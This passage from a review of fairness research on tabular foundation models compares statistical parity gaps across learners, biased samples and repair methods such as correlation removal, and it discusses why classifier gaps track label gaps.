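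*Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu, Khalil and Goel, 2026) compared TabPFN, a fine-tuned version of it and three standard learners. Each learned from 500 randomly chosen records and, separately, from 500 records from a biased selection. On Adult, for example, the biased selection left out 70% of a subgroup of women with long working hours. The table shows statistical parity gaps in points, averaged over two sensitive attributes and five runs, with the random sample first and the biased one second.

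| Learner | Adult | Bank | Law students |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 16 → 23 | 12 → 10 | 19 → 15 |
| TabPFN, fine-tuned | 16 → 23 | 12 → 9 | 19 → 15 |
| Random forest | 12 → 16 | 11 → 8 | 12 → 12 |
| Small neural network | 16 → 25 | 12 → 11 | 16 → 16 |
| Logistic regression | 13 → 21 | 7 → 5 | 14 → 12 |

On Adult and the bank data, the biased selection moved every learner's gap in the same direction, but by different amounts. On a small dataset of heart patients, the direction varied by learner, and no gap changed by more than 3 points. This suggests that the data often determines the direction of a change, while the learner affects its size. Liu and colleagues do not report the label gaps in their samples, so the results cannot show whether the classifiers' gaps followed the label gaps.

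They also write that TabPFN is fairer than the standard learners with only 500 Adult records. But in their random samples of that size, the random forest and logistic regression had smaller parity gaps than TabPFN.

Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, tested three ways of repairing the examples:

- choosing equal numbers of examples from each group,
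- removing the linear correlation between each feature and the sensitive attribute,
- keeping only examples whose group another model could not determine with 95% confidence.

The table shows TabPFN's average statistical parity gaps, in points, over ten runs of fivefold cross-validation. In the last column, TabPFN itself predicted the group.

| Prediction task | No repair | Equal group sizes | Correlation removal | Uncertain examples only |
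|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 14.2 | 14.1 | 26.8 | 8.9 |
| Attractiveness (CelebA) | 14.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 10.0 |
| Commuting time | 9.8 | 10.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| German credit | 5.1 | 5.9 | 11.8 | 4.7 |
| Moving home | 2.3 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| Public health insurance | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Diabetes | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Employment | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 0.8 |

Equalising group sizes changed the gap by less than one point on every task. Equalising the sizes leaves each group's label rate the same on average, so a classifier that follows the labels should change little.

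Correlation removal nearly doubled the gap on the income task, although it changed no labels. The method shifts every feature by an amount that depends on the person's group, and the shift can reveal the group. Suppose it subtracts 0.3 from men's ages and adds 0.3 to women's. A 40-year-old man is then recorded as 39.7 and a 40-year-old woman as 40.3, so the decimals reveal their sex. On the income task, TabPFN predicted sex with 77% accuracy from the original features and 100% from the shifted ones.

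The repair makes the linear correlation zero but raises the total variation distance between the groups to its maximum. Kenfack and colleagues found that TabPFN's accuracy in predicting sex fell to 54% when they transformed only the examples and left new people's features unchanged. The income predictions were also fairer than with no repair. Feature repairs usually have to be applied to new people too, but here doing so revealed their sex.

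Keeping only uncertain examples narrowed the gap on seven of the eight tasks and lowered accuracy by less than one point on each. On public health insurance, where the original gap was small, both the gap and accuracy got slightly worse. In a separate test on Adult, the selection reduced the gap from 17.0 points to 5.5 and accuracy from 85.7% to 82.1%.

The examples left after this selection contain less information about the group, but there are also fewer of them, and their label gap, which Kenfack and colleagues do not report, may be different. The number of examples is probably not the main cause, because TabPFN's gap changed little once it had more than about 700 examples. The experiment can't separate the effect of having less group information from the effect of any change in the label gap.

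*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test of correlation removal with XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. Correlation removal again severely worsened fairness when sex was the sensitive attribute and income was the label, so the problem is not limited to foundation models.

They also compared learners on 120 prediction tasks from American census surveys, covering five labels, three sensitive attributes and eight states. The two most accurate, TabPFNv2.5 and TabICLv2, were also the least fair. Greater accuracy on unrepaired labels should bring a classifier's gap closer to the label gap, which may be large. But the older learners were similarly unfair and generally less accurate, so accuracy alone does not explain the pattern.

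Their own model, FairTFM, is trained before release to ignore whichever attribute the user marks as sensitive in the examples, and the user does not have to repair any labels. FairTFM reduced the fairness gaps by 32% to 75% compared with the strongest ordinary foundation model, while accuracy fell by 2% to 11%.

### Learners, error levels and group sizes

Before any repair, quite different classifiers had gaps close to the label gap on Adult. The label gap was about 19.5 points, and a decision tree, a linear classifier, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a neural network from three of the studies had gaps of 16 to 19 points. After repairs that brought the label gap below one point, classifiers' gaps ranged from almost zero with preferential sampling to almost 25 points in the relabelling experiments of Liu, Li and colleagues.

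A likely reason is that relabelling and reweighting weaken the link between features and labels. In the original data, features such as occupation predict income for both sexes, and most learners pick up the same pattern. After a repair, people with similar features can have different labels or weights depending on their sex, and learners differ in how much of the original pattern they keep.

The two gaps usually track each other more closely when the classifier makes fewer errors, as the bound predicts. They tracked closely in the Canadian census data, where classifiers made few errors, and poorly on COMPAS with its original labels, where classifiers made many. Zhao and Gordon's network made many errors, but the gaps still tracked closely because the errors nearly cancelled out. Most of these studies report only overall accuracy, which does not show whether errors cancel.

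There is less evidence on group size. Equalising the number of examples from each group barely changed TabPFN's gaps, but it also left fewer examples from the larger group. In the bias-injection audit, group size and label rate changed together in most settings. None of these experiments supports a rule about how large a group must be for the two gaps to match.
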